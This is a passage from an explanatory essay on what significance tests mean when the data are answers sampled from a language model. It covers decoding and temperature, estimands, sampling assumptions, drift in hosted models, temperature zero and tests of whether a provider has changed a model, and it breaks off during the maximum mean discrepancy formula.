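# What Significance Tests Mean When the Data Are Sampled Answers from a Language Model

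## How model answers are sampled and what a significance test assumes

A significance test is a statistical way to judge whether a difference between two groups of observations is larger than chance variation would usually produce. Ting (2026), in *The Rise of Null Hypothesis Significance Testing (NHST)*, traces much of its logic to Ronald Fisher, a statistician who analyzed field experiments at the Rothamsted agricultural station between 1919 and 1933. Researchers in medicine and psychology later adopted such tests for data from patients and volunteers. Some researchers now apply them to text from large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In a typical study, researchers ask a model the same question a few hundred times, change part of the wording, ask the same model the new version a few hundred times, and report a p-value for the difference between the two sets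 of answers.

The arithmetic of a significance test is the same when the data are answers sampled from a language model. The meaning of the result is less obvious, because a few hundred answers from one model differ from one answer each from a few hundred people. Interpreting the result requires knowing how a model produces an answer and what the test assumes about the data.

### How a model generates an answer

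A language model writes one *token* at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark, and each model has a fixed vocabulary of them. Pietsch (2026), in *Words as Difference Makers*, gives 50,257 tokens for GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and more than 200,000 for some current models. To continue a text, the model processes all the text so far (the question, any hidden instructions and the answer up to that point) and computes a raw score, called a *logit*, for every token in the vocabulary. Logits can be positive or negative, and a token with a higher logit is more likely to come next.

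The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(sᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ / T)

Here sᵢ is the score of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the *temperature*, a positive number that the user or the provider sets. The exponential makes every term positive, and the division makes the probabilities add up to one.

Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through a toy case: a customer-service system with only four possible next tokens, whose scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. At a temperature of 1 the exponentials are 12.182, 3.857, 2.718 and 0.368, which sum to 19.125. The first token therefore has probability 12.182 / 19.125, or 0.637. The same four scores give quite different probabilities at other temperatures:

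| Temperature | Look up order | Escalate case | Ask for clarification | Deny request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.869 | 0.087 | 0.043 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.637 | 0.202 | 0.142 | 0.019 |
| 2 | 0.453 | 0.255 | 0.214 | 0.079 |

Lowering the temperature shifts probability from the other tokens to the top-scoring one. As the temperature approaches zero, sampling approaches *greedy decoding*, which always picks the top-scoring token.

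At temperatures above zero, the software that selects tokens (the *decoder*) chooses at random. It lays the probabilities end to end along a line from 0 to 1, generates a number in that range, and takes the token whose segment contains the number. In the toy case at temperature 1, it takes the first token if the number is below 0.637, the second if it is from 0.637 to 0.839, and so on. The numbers come from a pseudo-random generator, a deterministic algorithm that starts from a value called a seed, so the same seed, scores and software produce the same choice. Many systems also shorten the list of tokens before the draw. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p.

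Greedy decoding, which always takes the likeliest token, tends to produce repetitive text, as Hydari and Iqbal point out. Pietsch notes that text reads as more varied and more human when less probable tokens are sometimes chosen.

After picking a token, the decoder adds it to the text and the model computes new scores. This repeats until the decoder picks a token that marks the end of the answer. The probability of a complete answer is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on all the tokens before it. *Large Language Models* (2026), a mathematical treatment, states that drawing token by token yields an exact draw from the model's probability distribution over whole sequences that begin with the prompt.

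A researcher who collects answers from a model is sampling from its *output distribution*, the probability of each possible answer under one *configuration*, meaning a fixed model version, full prompt, temperature and other generation settings. Nobody can write this distribution out, because there are too many possible answers. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a choice of 50,000 tokens at each step gives about 9.5 × 10⁹³ possible continuations of only twenty tokens. The researcher can instead draw answers and estimate some feature of the distribution, such as the share that say "yes". That share is the total probability of every answer the researcher would score as a yes, whether it is one word or a page of argument. If the model writes out its reasoning first, that reasoning is sampled too, and the share adds up over all the reasoning that could have come before a yes.

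The same prompt can give different answers because separate runs use different random numbers, and a single early difference changes the text on which all later scores depend. An answer that happens to open with "Yes" will usually go on to defend yes. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025), a philosophical paper, points out that at any temperature above zero, a model can give inconsistent answers to the same question on different occasions, even though nothing in the context explains the change.

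Answers from commercial services often vary even at a temperature of zero, which should eliminate the variation. Hydari and Iqbal, following He and collaborators at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, attribute much of this to batching. Servers process many users' requests together, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the hardware adds rounded numbers, which shifts the tokens' scores very slightly. When two tokens nearly tie for the highest score, this can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the answer may then differ. Providers can also update a model or its servers, so a configuration that a researcher reaches through a commercial service is only approximately fixed.

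### The logic of a significance test

Fisher's 1922 paper on the foundations of statistics distinguished a population and its parameters from a sample and its statistics, which earlier writers had often confused. In Ting's account, the *population* is the entire class of objects of interest, and the *sample* is the part that the researcher has drawn at random and observed. A *parameter* is a number that describes the population, such as the share of all voters who favour a candidate, and a *statistic* is the corresponding number in the sample. The *estimand* is the parameter that the researcher wants to estimate.

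Two samples from the same population will seldom give exactly the same statistic. The distribution of a statistic's values over many repeated samples is its *sampling distribution*, and the standard deviation of that distribution is the *standard error*. The standard error is easily confused with the standard deviation of the data. *Interpreting Randomized Controlled Trials*, a guide to trial statistics with examples from cancer medicine, treats the standard deviation as a measure of variability, or how much individual observations differ, and the standard error as a measure of uncertainty, or how far off the estimate may be. For a mean, the standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the sample size. For example, if the true share of yes answers to a yes/no question is 50%, the standard deviation of single answers, scored 1 for yes and 0 for no, is 0.5 regardless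 of the number of answers. The standard error of the observed share is 3.5 percentage points with 200 answers and half that with 800.

The *null hypothesis* is the claim the researcher tests, most often that there is no difference. In a fertiliser trial, it would be that treated and untreated plots have the same average yield. For model answers, it is usually that two configurations have the same output distribution, or the same mean or share. The researcher then computes a test statistic, which measures how far the data are from what the null hypothesis predicts, typically in standard errors. The *p-value* is the probability of a test statistic at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis and all the test's other assumptions are true. By convention, many fields call a result "statistically significant" when p is below 0.05.

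The clause about the other assumptions is essential to the definition. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, insist that a p-value tests all the assumptions behind the calculation, and that a researcher cannot tell from a small p-value alone which assumption is wrong. Ting's list of common assumptions includes random sampling or random assignment, independent observations from the same distribution, and a decision to report the result that did not depend on the p-value.

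A significance test also assumes that the researcher fixed the number of observations in advance. Patra and Jha (2026), in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, simulated two-group studies with no real effect in which the analyst checked the data up to 100 times and stopped at the first p below 0.05. This produced a false positive in 37.6% of studies, compared with the nominal 5%. Researchers can easily be tempted to keep sampling a language model until the result is significant, because another fifty answers cost little.

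A *confidence interval* gives a range of values instead of a yes-or-no result. One way to build a 95% interval is to test every possible size of difference and keep those for which p exceeds 0.05. The 95% describes the procedure rather than any single interval, which either contains the true value or does not. If a valid study were repeated many times, about 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the true value.

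An *effect size* is how large the difference is, either in raw units such as percentage points or divided by the spread of the observations. A p-value is no substitute for it. Wasserstein and Lazar (2016) warn in *The ASA's Statement on p-Values*, which gives the American Statistical Association's position, that even a tiny effect can produce a small p-value if the sample is large enough.

### Random sampling and random assignment

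A researcher can choose a study's participants at random and can also assign them to conditions at random. The textbook formulas look much the same in either case, but they support different conclusions.

*Random sampling* supports conclusions about the population sampled. In a simple random sample of 200 people, every possible set of 200 was equally likely to be chosen, so the sample differs from the population only by chance, and the standard error measures how large that difference tends to be. Random sampling does not show what causes a difference. If a random survey finds that children who use a reading app read better, the reason may be that they also have keener teachers.

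*Random assignment* supports a conclusion about cause. When a coin flip decides which children get the app, only chance can put more of the children with keen teachers in one group, and the test already allows for chance. A difference too large to be chance can then be attributed to the app's effect on the children in the study. Random assignment doesn't show whether the app would have that effect on other children.

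Some studies have both random sampling and random assignment. *Interpreting Randomized Controlled Trials* describes a researcher who samples names at random from a voter list and then decides at random which of those voters will get a letter urging them to vote. Clinical trials almost never have both, because their participants are a convenience sample, made up of patients who were eligible, had access to the trial and agreed to enrol. On the guide's fairly strict view, a trial can give a valid margin of error for the comparison between two drugs, but not for the survival rate of patients in general on either drug. To apply the comparison to other patients, a doctor has to assume that they share the biological mechanism the effect depends on.

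Statisticians have built tests on both random sampling and random assignment. According to *A roadmap to using randomization in clinical trials*, the usual approach in trials is to assume that the participants came from an infinite population of patients. The alternative relies only on the random assignment of participants to groups. Statisticians hold the observed outcomes fixed and calculate how often a new random split of the same participants would produce a difference between groups at least as large as the observed one.

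A study of model answers has genuine random sampling, which few trials have, because the decoder draws each answer from the output distribution by a known chance procedure. It also comes close to making two copies of one person and treating them differently, a thought experiment that the guide to trials describes as impossible with patients. A researcher can start the same model afresh as often as necessary and give it either prompt. Random assignment still has a small use. If all the requests with one prompt go out on Monday and all the others on Tuesday, an overnight update by the provider could be mistaken for an effect of the wording. Sending the requests in random order guards against that.

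### A worked example

Suppose a researcher sends two versions of a yes/no question, prompt A and prompt B, to the same model 200 times each, with the same settings and a new conversation every time. Prompt A gets 124 yes answers (62%) and prompt B gets 100 (50%), a difference of 12 percentage points.

The null hypothesis is that the probability of a yes is the same under both prompts. If so, the best estimate of that one probability pools all the answers:

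(124 + 100) / 400 = 0.56

The standard error of the difference, still under the null hypothesis, is

√(0.56 × 0.44 × (1/200 + 1/200)) = 0.0496

or about 5 percentage points. The test statistic is the observed difference in units of that standard error:

z = 0.12 / 0.0496 = 2.42

With samples of this size, z closely follows the standard normal (bell-shaped) curve when the null hypothesis is true. The p-value is the total area under the curve beyond 2.42 in either direction, which is about 0.016. That is about the same as the probability of a fair coin landing heads six times in a row (1 in 64).

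For the confidence interval the researcher drops the assumption that the two probabilities are equal, so each prompt contributes its own variance:

√(0.62 × 0.38/200 + 0.50 × 0.50/200) = 0.0493

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or 9.7 percentage points, to each side of the estimated 12-point difference, so it runs from about 2 to about 22 points. Dividing the difference (0.12) by the pooled standard deviation of the answers (0.496) gives an effect size of 0.24.

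The test that relies only on random assignment gives almost the same numbers, so a reader can't tell from the numbers alone which kind of randomness a test assumes. If the researcher repeatedly shuffles the 224 yes answers and 176 no answers into two groups of 200, the gap between their yes rates has a standard deviation of 4.97 percentage points, compared with 4.96 from the formula above.

The difference between a 50% and a 62% share of "Yes" answers also corresponds to a small difference in token scores inside the model. Suppose the whole answer is a single token and only "Yes" and "No" have any real chance of being sampled. By the softmax formula at temperature 1, the two tokens have equal scores if "Yes" has a 50% share, and "Yes" leads by 0.49 if it has a 62% share. At temperature 0.5, the same lead would give "Yes" a 73% share.

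In a survey, 400 answers would normally come from 400 people. Here one model gave all 400, so the sample size is the number of times the researcher queried it. The arithmetic is correct in both cases, but the researcher still has to work out what the result shows, and whether it is about these two prompts, this model, language models in general, or the people whose writing the model learned from.

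## What population the sampled answers come from

The 400 answers in the worked example are random samples from two populations, the model's output distributions under prompt A and prompt B. Fisher (1922), in *On the Mathematical Foundations of Theoretical Statistics*, wrote that every practical statistician must frequently ask, "Of what population is this a random sample?" Researchers who study people can often give only a vague answer, but a researcher who samples from a language model can specify the population exactly, as long as the provider runs the model as the researcher assumes.

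### The estimand

Let m stand for the model version, x for the full prompt and g for the generation settings, such as the temperature. Together they make up the configuration. P(a | m, x, g) is the probability of answer a under that configuration. The researcher also needs a scoring rule f, which turns each answer into a number, such as 1 for a yes and 0 for anything else. The estimand is the average score:

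θ(m, x, g) = Σₐ f(a) · P(a | m, x, g)

The sum runs over all possible answers. For a yes/no question, θ is simply the share of yes answers. The worked example estimates a difference between two such quantities:

Δ = θ(m, x_A, g) − θ(m, x_B, g)

Nothing inside the brackets varies at random. In *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, Dixon (2026) formalizes much the same structure in probability theory and treats prompts as fixed settings of the experiment, with no sampling distribution of their own. The standard error in the worked example therefore covers variation among answers to these two prompts, but not variation among prompts.

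The scoring rule matters as much as the configuration. In a clinical example from Dixon, the probability of "urgent review" is 0.45 under one prompt, and the probability of "immediate escalation" is 0.15. Under a reworded prompt with the same information, the probabilities are 0.20 and 0.40. A researcher who counts only the exact phrase "urgent review" will find a large drop, while one who counts both phrases as urgent will find a total of 0.60 under both prompts. Both findings are correct because the two scoring rules define different estimands.

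This use of a test is *descriptive* because it supports inferences only from the sampled answers to the output distribution that produced them. If the researcher holds everything else fixed, Δ is also the effect of replacing prompt B with prompt A in that configuration, though the test does not identify which feature of the wording caused the effect. Researchers need other evidence to establish whether the difference would appear with other wordings, other models or human respondents.

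### Why the random sampling is literal

The case for treating model answers as a true random sample rests on three premises. First, the model's *weights*, the numbers it learned in training and uses to compute token scores, stay fixed while it answers, whereas a person who hears the same question twice remembers the first time. Second, each request starts from a fresh context containing only the prompt, so earlier answers cannot influence later ones. Third, the decoder uses new pseudo-random numbers for every answer.

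If all three hold, every answer has the same distribution, and the probability of any particular set of n answers is the product of their separate probabilities:

P(a₁, …, aₙ) = P(a₁ | m, x, g) × … × P(aₙ | m, x, g)

This is the textbook definition of independent draws from one distribution. Survey researchers usually have to assume something like it, but here it follows from how the software works.

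Pseudo-random numbers are a minor worry, since a good generator behaves like a random one for this purpose. Reusing a seed is a more practical danger. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a mode of SGLang, a program for running language models, that makes answers reproducible above temperature zero if the user supplies a seed with each request. A researcher who sends the same prompt and seed 200 times in that mode gets the same answer 200 times, which amounts to a single draw. Using 200 different seeds makes the sample varied and still reproducible. If both prompts use the same list of seeds, however, the two groups share random numbers, and the standard-error formula for separate samples no longer applies.

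### Where hosted models depart from the ideal

Researchers can check all three premises if they run the model on their own computer, but they have to assume some of them if they use it through a company's servers.

**Silent updates.** Providers may put a new version of a model behind an old name, as *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) warns. OpenAI returns a "system fingerprint" with its answers to help users notice these changes. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, tried to measure how common changes are. They sent the single letter "x" to an endpoint (an address where a provider serves one model), asked for one token back, and recorded the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. They then compared the averages from different times with a permutation test, the shuffling procedure described earlier. Their null hypothesis was that the endpoint had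 the same output distribution both times. They used the test purely descriptively. A rejection shows that something changed, but they do not try to tell whether the cause was new weights, new hidden instructions or new hardware.

They monitored 189 endpoints hourly for more than four months. At the provider Fireworks, they detected 9 likely changes in 4.1 endpoint-years, or about 2.2 per endpoint per year. At Chutes, another provider, the rate was 0.8. If changes arrive at a steady rate of 2.2 a year, a study that collects its answers in one afternoon has well under a 1% chance of spanning a change, while a study that takes a month has about a 17% chance. In the month-long study, half the answers might come from version m₁ and half from version m₂, and the observed share would then estimate the average of θ(m₁, x, g) and θ(m₂, x, g). Sending the two prompts in random order keeps their comparison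 fair, but the result then describes a mixture of two models, and a replication a year later may test a third.

Hidden instructions are part of the prompt x, and they can change too. Chauvin and colleagues mention three incidents in 2025 in which users of the social network X received answers from a version of xAI's chatbot Grok whose system instructions had been altered.

The settings g that the model runs with can also differ from those in the researcher's script. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a study in which language models sat a graduate economics exam, set the temperature to zero on every call. OpenAI's service returns an error when that setting is used with its reasoning models. The same call went through without an error on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers' models. DeepSeek's documentation for its reasoning model states that setting the temperature causes no error and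 has no effect. Answers collected this way may still be independent draws from one distribution, but the paper's methods section will describe a different one.

Hydari and Iqbal explain that a seed controls only the random choice of tokens. Fixing the seed therefore does not prevent the small shifts in token scores that batching causes.

Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured the shifts by running exam questions 50 times each on four models of 8 to 12 billion parameters, alongside varying numbers of other questions. They recorded the probabilities of the ten most likely tokens at each step. About 90% of these probabilities varied by less than 0.01 percentage points over the 50 runs, and roughly 1% varied by as much as 5 points. The variation was negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1 and much larger between about 0.1 and 0.9.

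The softmax function explains the pattern. Suppose rounding raises the score of "Yes" by 0.1 relative to "No", and all other tokens have negligible probability. A probability of 0.50 for "Yes" then rises by 2.5 percentage points, while a probability of 0.99 rises by about 0.1 percentage points. The shifts are largest for yes/no questions on which the model's probabilities are nearly even. Fu and colleagues used one processor at a time and expect more variation when a model is spread over several.

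If server conditions vary independently from request to request, the answers are still independent draws from an output distribution averaged over those conditions, and the usual formulas apply. But if all the requests go out in one burst and share the same shift in the output distribution, the formulas understate the error, and in very large samples they can understate it badly. Suppose the shift has a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. With 200 answers and a true share of 50%, the standard error would rise only from 3.5 points to 3.7. With 10,000 answers, it would be 1.1 points instead of the 0.5 that the formula gives.

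**Caching.** Programs that serve models often store the intermediate calculations for a prompt that many requests share. This saves time, and the decoder still draws each answer afresh. A cache of finished answers is far more damaging. A gateway, or the researcher's own script, may answer a repeated request with the stored answer, so that 200 requests yield a single observation. If a long answer repeats word for word at temperature 1, this kind of cache is usually the cause. One-word answers often repeat even without a cache, so the researcher has to check that it is off.

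**Shared conversation history.** If a researcher asks the question 200 times in one conversation, each answer after the first comes from a distribution conditional on all the earlier answers, because the prompt x includes them. The 200 answers amount to one draw of a long conversation. Memory features in consumer chat apps can cause a milder version of the same problem by carrying information from one conversation into the next.

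### Human samples and hypothetical populations

In an ordinary opinion poll, the pollster draws n people at random from a finite population of N. Jerzy Neyman worked out the theory of this kind of inference in 1934. *Alternative Model-Based and Design-Based Frameworks for Inference From Samples to Populations* (Sterba, 2009) calls it design-based, because the known probabilities of selection justify the conclusion without any assumptions about how people form their opinions. Because the population is finite, statisticians multiply the standard error by √(1 − n/N), which lowers it by 29% when the sample includes half the population and to zero when it includes everyone. This correction does not apply to model answers, because the decoder can always produce more of them and so there is no N.

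Many studies of people don't use random samples. Sterba cites a count in which 76% of observational studies in the 2006 issues of four psychology journals used non-random samples. *Can p-values be meaningfully interpreted without random sampling?* (Hirschauer, Grüner and colleagues, 2020) argues that p-values are essentially uninterpretable for such data unless the researcher can correct for how people entered the sample. Without a random sample, the p-value has no sampling distribution to refer to.

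Their example of a correction shows how much a researcher would need to know. A survey goes to 500 men and 500 women, and 100 men and 50 women reply. The men average 7 on some measure and the women 4, so the plain average of the replies is 6. Weighting each reply by the number of people it represents gives 5.5. The weighting works only if sex is the only thing that affected who replied, and in a real survey people may decline for reasons that nobody recorded.

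Fisher's approach is more permissive. He treated data as a random sample from a *hypothetical infinite population* of everything that the same causal conditions could produce. In his account, saying that a die has a one-in-six chance of landing on five means that exactly one-sixth of an infinite number of throws would be fives if the die stayed "in its original condition". The claim is true of that imaginary series even though a real die wears out.

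When this approach is applied to people, Sterba says the researcher must supply a statistical model of how the outcomes arise, an assumption about the distribution of the errors, and an adjustment for any way in which the sample departs from a simple random one. Hirschauer and colleagues accept the idea only in a narrow form. If a lecturer surveys the 100 students who happen to be in class on a Monday morning, the infinite population consists of other results that the same random process might have produced for those 100 students, not results for other students.

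A language model fits Fisher's description unusually well. The "causal conditions" are the weights, the prompt and the settings, and the researcher can extend the series of throws at will. The weights do not wear out as a die does, although a provider can replace them overnight. Sampling from a model also meets Hirschauer and colleagues' stricter requirement that a real random process generate the data, because the decoder is such a process.

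### When the data are all there is

Berk, Western and Weiss (1995), in *Statistical inference for apparent populations*, use the term *apparent population* for a dataset that contains every case there is, such as one covering all fifty American states. No more cases could be collected even in principle, so the dataset is not a sample in the usual sense.

Alexander (2015), in *What's more general than a whole population?*, asks when a p-value is meaningful for data that cover a whole population. In a presidential election with full turnout, a margin of error for the winner's share would be pointless, since the votes cast decide the outcome. For a registry of every case of some cancer in a country, a confidence interval for the share of female patients makes sense only if the analyst has a wider target in mind, such as future patients or patients in neighbouring countries. Its validity then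 depends on how well the registry represents them. Alexander reviewed 13 whole-population studies that reported p-values or confidence intervals in their abstracts, and only two mentioned a wider population to which the results might apply.

Gelman's *How does statistical analysis differ when analyzing the entire population rather than a sample?* also allows treating the observed cases as the product of an underlying probability model. Language-model answers come from such a model, which exists as running software, so researchers don't have to invent and defend one as they would for the fifty states.

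Four hundred answers from an experiment are therefore not an apparent population. They would be one if the question were only about those answers. Suppose a company wants to know how many customers its chatbot refused to help in March, and it has the complete log. It can count them and doesn't need a p-value. If the company wants to know how often the same configuration would refuse similar customers in April, it needs statistical inference.

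The four situations compare as follows:

| Data | Population the test can reach | Source of the randomness |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample of voters | All voters on the list | The draw of names |
| Students who happen to be in class | Other possible results for the same students | An assumption |
| Every case in a cancer registry | A wider group, if the analyst can justify one | An assumption |
| Answers sampled from a model | The output distribution of one configuration | The decoder's random numbers |

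Model sampling has less risk of selection bias than the classroom survey because every part of the population can be sampled and there is no nonresponse. A model may refuse to answer the question, but the refusal is itself a draw from the output distribution, and the researcher can count it. Discarding refusals reintroduces selection. If 200 requests produce 100 yes answers, 60 no answers and 40 refusals, the yes share is 50% of all answers and 62.5% of the answers that were not refusals. These are different estimands, and a prompt that changes only the refusal rate will affect them differently.

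The target is also much narrower. A convenience sample of 200 students gives at least some information about how people differ, because it contains 200 different people, but 200 answers from one configuration give no information about how models or prompts differ. Sampling 2,000 more answers would narrow the confidence interval for θ(m, x, g) without reducing the uncertainty about any other configuration.

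### Probabilities a researcher can read directly

Sometimes researchers don't even need to infer the output distribution from samples. If the whole answer is one token and the provider reports token probabilities, they can get the estimand directly from those probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues found that 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter returned log probabilities, usually for the 5 to 20 most likely tokens.

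Suppose the log probability of "Yes" is −0.478 under prompt A and −0.693 under prompt B. The probabilities are e^(−0.478) = 0.62 and e^(−0.693) = 0.50, so the difference is 12 percentage points. This difference has no sampling error, so there is nothing for a p-value to measure. Sampling is a very slow way to get the same information. If the true share is 50%, a standard error of 0.1 percentage points requires 250,000 answers.

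"Yes", "yes" and "YES" may be separate tokens, so the researcher has to add up their probabilities. The reported values are normally for temperature 1, and the researcher has to convert them with the softmax formula for any other temperature. The list of tokens is incomplete, but the resulting error is easy to bound. If the listed tokens have a total probability of 0.998, the missing ones can change the share of yes answers by at most 0.2 percentage points.

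Numerical variation also affects these log probability readings. Chauvin and colleagues sent the letter "x" to GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, over two weeks in August 2025, and the log probabilities fluctuated around their averages. A careful researcher will average several readings. The standard error of that average reflects variation in the servers' computations, and it is usually far smaller than the standard error from counting the same number of yes and no answers.

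The method fails when the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, because the probability of "Yes" depends on that reasoning and there are too many possible versions to sum over. The researcher can still sample 200 pieces of reasoning, read the probability of "Yes" after each, and average the 200 probabilities. This removes the randomness of the final token, but the average still depends on which reasoning was sampled, so the researcher again needs a standard error.

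### Temperature zero

*The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) notes that output at temperature zero is in theory deterministic. All the probability is then on a single answer, so the standard error is zero after one request and further requests add no information.

Statistical software will calculate a p-value anyway. If prompt A gives 200 yes answers and prompt B gives 200 no answers, the formula from the worked example yields z = 20 and a p-value of about 5 × 10⁻⁸⁹. The calculation assumes that the answers to each prompt could have come out differently. They could not, so the researcher has only two observations, one for each prompt.

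The difference in probability between the two prompts may also be tiny. Suppose the answer is one token and "Yes" has a probability of 51% under one prompt and 49% under the other at temperature 1, with "No" taking the rest. At temperature zero, the first prompt always gives "Yes" and the second always gives "No". If the probabilities of "Yes" were 95% and 51%, both prompts would always give "Yes" at temperature zero, so the answers would show no difference.

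In practice, hosted models vary at temperature zero. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark for the cultural values that models express, cites a demonstration by Thinking Machines Lab in which 1,000 runs of one prompt on a large open-weight model produced 80 distinct answers. With software that makes the calculations independent of batch size, all 1,000 were identical. A p-value computed from the first set of runs would refer to a population of server conditions, which studies are rarely about. LMSYS reports that its version of such software slows generation by about 34% on average.

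A p-value at temperature zero can be meaningful if it refers to something else that varies, most often the test questions. Suppose a researcher draws 100 questions at random from a large bank and asks each one once. The randomness comes from drawing the questions, and the population is the bank. If the researcher wrote the 100 questions instead, the objection from Hirschauer and colleagues applies to them as it would to a roomful of students.

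Even then, temperature zero is a doubtful choice. *GYROval* cites Miller's warning that lowering the temperature may only move variation from the answers to the questions, or else bias the result. In Miller's true/false example, the variance rises from 1/12 to 1/4. Those are the values for a test on which the model's probability of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. The variance of these probabilities triples at temperature zero because each becomes 0 if it was below one half and 1 if it was above. The average can also move. *GYROval* gives a shift from 2/3 to 3/4, which happens if the frequency of each probability is proportional to its size.

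With 100 questions and the even spread, the standard error of the average score is 5 percentage points at temperature zero, and asking each question again does not reduce it. At temperature 1, the standard error is also 5 points with one answer per question, but it falls towards 2.9 points as each question is asked more times.

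## What a p-value can and cannot say about two sets of model answers

In the worked example, yes shares of 62% and 50% gave a p-value of 0.016, which supports the conclusion that the two configurations probably differ in how often they answer yes. The p-value does not show whether the answers differ in other ways, such as their length or the reasons they contain. The conclusion also depends on the sampling assumptions, such as a fresh conversation for each request.

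The p-value does not give the size of the difference. With 10,000 answers per prompt instead of 200, a gap of only 1.7 percentage points would also produce p = 0.016. Neither the p-value nor the size of the difference shows how important it is, because that depends on what the answers are for. A 12-point change in how often a medical chatbot tells people to call an ambulance could lead to deaths, while the same change in how often it opens with a greeting hardly matters. The p-value also does not show which feature of the wording caused the difference.

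The calculation of a p-value assumes that the null hypothesis is true, so p = 0.016 does not mean, as many readers think, that the null has a 1.6% probability of being true. That probability also depends on how plausible the null was before anyone collected data. Suppose an auditor tests 1,000 hosted models for unannounced changes, and 100 of them have changed. If the test detects 77% of real changes and raises a false alarm for 5% of unchanged models, it flags 77 changed models and 45 unchanged ones. About 37% of the flagged models, all with p below 0.05, have therefore not changed.

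### The case against testing simulation output

Ecologists argued about significance tests on computer output before anyone ran them on chatbot answers. White, Rassweiler and colleagues objected to tests that compare simulation runs with different parameter values or formulas in *Ecologists should not use statistical significance tests to interpret simulation model results*, published online in 2013. Their argument has two premises.

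One is that the researcher chooses the number of runs. Extra field observations are difficult and expensive to collect, so ecologists can detect only fairly large effects, and a significant result is likely to matter biologically. Simulation runs are so easy to add that a significant result no longer suggests an effect large enough to matter. In their words, "one can literally choose the desired p-value by setting the number of runs."

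The other premise is that the researcher already knows the null hypothesis is false, because the programmer gave the runs different formulas and so their outputs come from different distributions. If a test finds no difference, it has missed one that exists, and the result is only a reason to do more runs.

White and colleagues' main example is a simulation by Marzloff and collaborators of a rocky reef with lobsters, sea urchins and seaweeds. Marzloff's team tried three formulas for how the number of prey lobsters eat depends on the number available. They ran 8,000 simulations with each formula and got a p-value below 10⁻¹⁵. They acknowledged that the p-value was so small because there were so many runs, compared the results by eye, and concluded that the choice of formula had little effect. The test statistic (F = 67.5) supports that conclusion. In an ordinary analysis with a single outcome,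 it would mean that the formula accounted for about 0.6% of the variation between runs. White and colleagues agree that the p-value should be ignored, but would have preferred a measured effect size and a threshold, fixed beforehand, for ecological significance. They suspect that some researchers report such tests only because reviewers ask for them.

Troitzsch takes a similar view of social science simulations in *Analysing Simulation Results Statistically*. He describes repeated runs as samples from an unlimited universe of possible runs, much as the previous section described model answers. He thinks researchers should ask how large an effect is and what form it takes, since whether an effect exists is of little interest.

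The premise about the number of runs applies to language models almost unchanged. Suppose the true share of yes answers is 52.5% under prompt A and 47.5% under prompt B. For each study size, the table gives the p-value a researcher would get if the observed shares matched the true ones, and the percentage of studies that would reach p < 0.05.

| Answers per prompt | Standard error of the difference | p-value | Studies with p < 0.05 |
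|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.1 points | 0.48 | 11% |
| 1,000 | 2.2 points | 0.025 | 61% |
| 10,000 | 0.7 points | 10⁻¹² | nearly all |

The difference between the prompts is 5 points in every row. With 100 answers per prompt, 89% of studies would miss it, so a non-significant result from a sample that small is very weak evidence that two prompts are alike. With 10,000 answers, the p-value is extremely small, but the difference is no more important. Smaller differences need more answers to reach significance. An observed difference of 1 point reaches p = 0.05 at about 19,000 answers per prompt, and one of 0.1 points at about 1.9 million.

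### Whether two prompts can have the same output distribution

The premise about the null needs more argument, because nobody programmed a language model to treat two wordings differently. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) supplies most of that argument. After a model processes a prompt, it computes the scores for the next token from a list of numbers, its final internal state. The paper proves that, in a standard transformer, two different prompts almost surely lead to different final states.

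The proof treats the squared distance between the two states as a function of the model's weights. This function is *real-analytic*, a strong form of smoothness, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. Nikolaou and colleagues construct one choice of weights for which the distance is not zero, so the function is not zero everywhere. Training starts from random weights, which have probability zero of falling in a set with no volume. They also show that gradient descent, the usual training procedure, does not move the weights into that set. In billions of comparisons on six models, they never found two prompts with the same final state.

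Although the theorem is about internal states and a test on answers is about probabilities, different states should nearly always give different probabilities. This is because the token scores are a fixed linear function of the final state, and there are normally far more tokens than numbers in the state. There is also evidence that prompts leave traces in a model's output. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes SALVE, a method that searches for a prompt that would account for a given dataset. When a model had generated the dataset under a hidden prompt, SALVE approximately recovered that prompt.

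Different prompts can sometimes produce exactly the same output distribution. Nikolaou and colleagues note that quantization, which stores a model's numbers with fewer digits, can make two states identical. The decoder can also remove a difference. If "Yes" has a probability of 95% under one prompt and 97% under the other, top-p sampling with p = 0.9 discards every other token in both cases, so both prompts produce "Yes" 100% of the time. Outside such cases, a researcher who tests whether two prompts have exactly the same output distribution can be confident before sending any requests that they do not.

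That confidence is less useful than it sounds. White and colleagues could say that the three lobster formulas produce distinct dynamics because ecologists had already studied them theoretically. A researcher who rewords a prompt knows only that some probabilities will change. The change could be in the sixth decimal place or 20 percentage points, and the researcher usually doesn't know its direction.

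### Tests for a changed model

Sometimes the null hypothesis really could be true. A provider that claims to serve a particular model may be serving exactly that model, or it may have quietly substituted a cheaper one. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) collect answers to the same prompts from a provider and from a trusted copy of the model, and test whether the two sets come from the same distribution.

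Their test statistic is the *maximum mean discrepancy*, which compares the similarity of answers within each set to the similarity of answers across the two sets:

MMD² = (average similarity within set 1) + (average similarity within set 2) − 2 × (average similarity between the sets)

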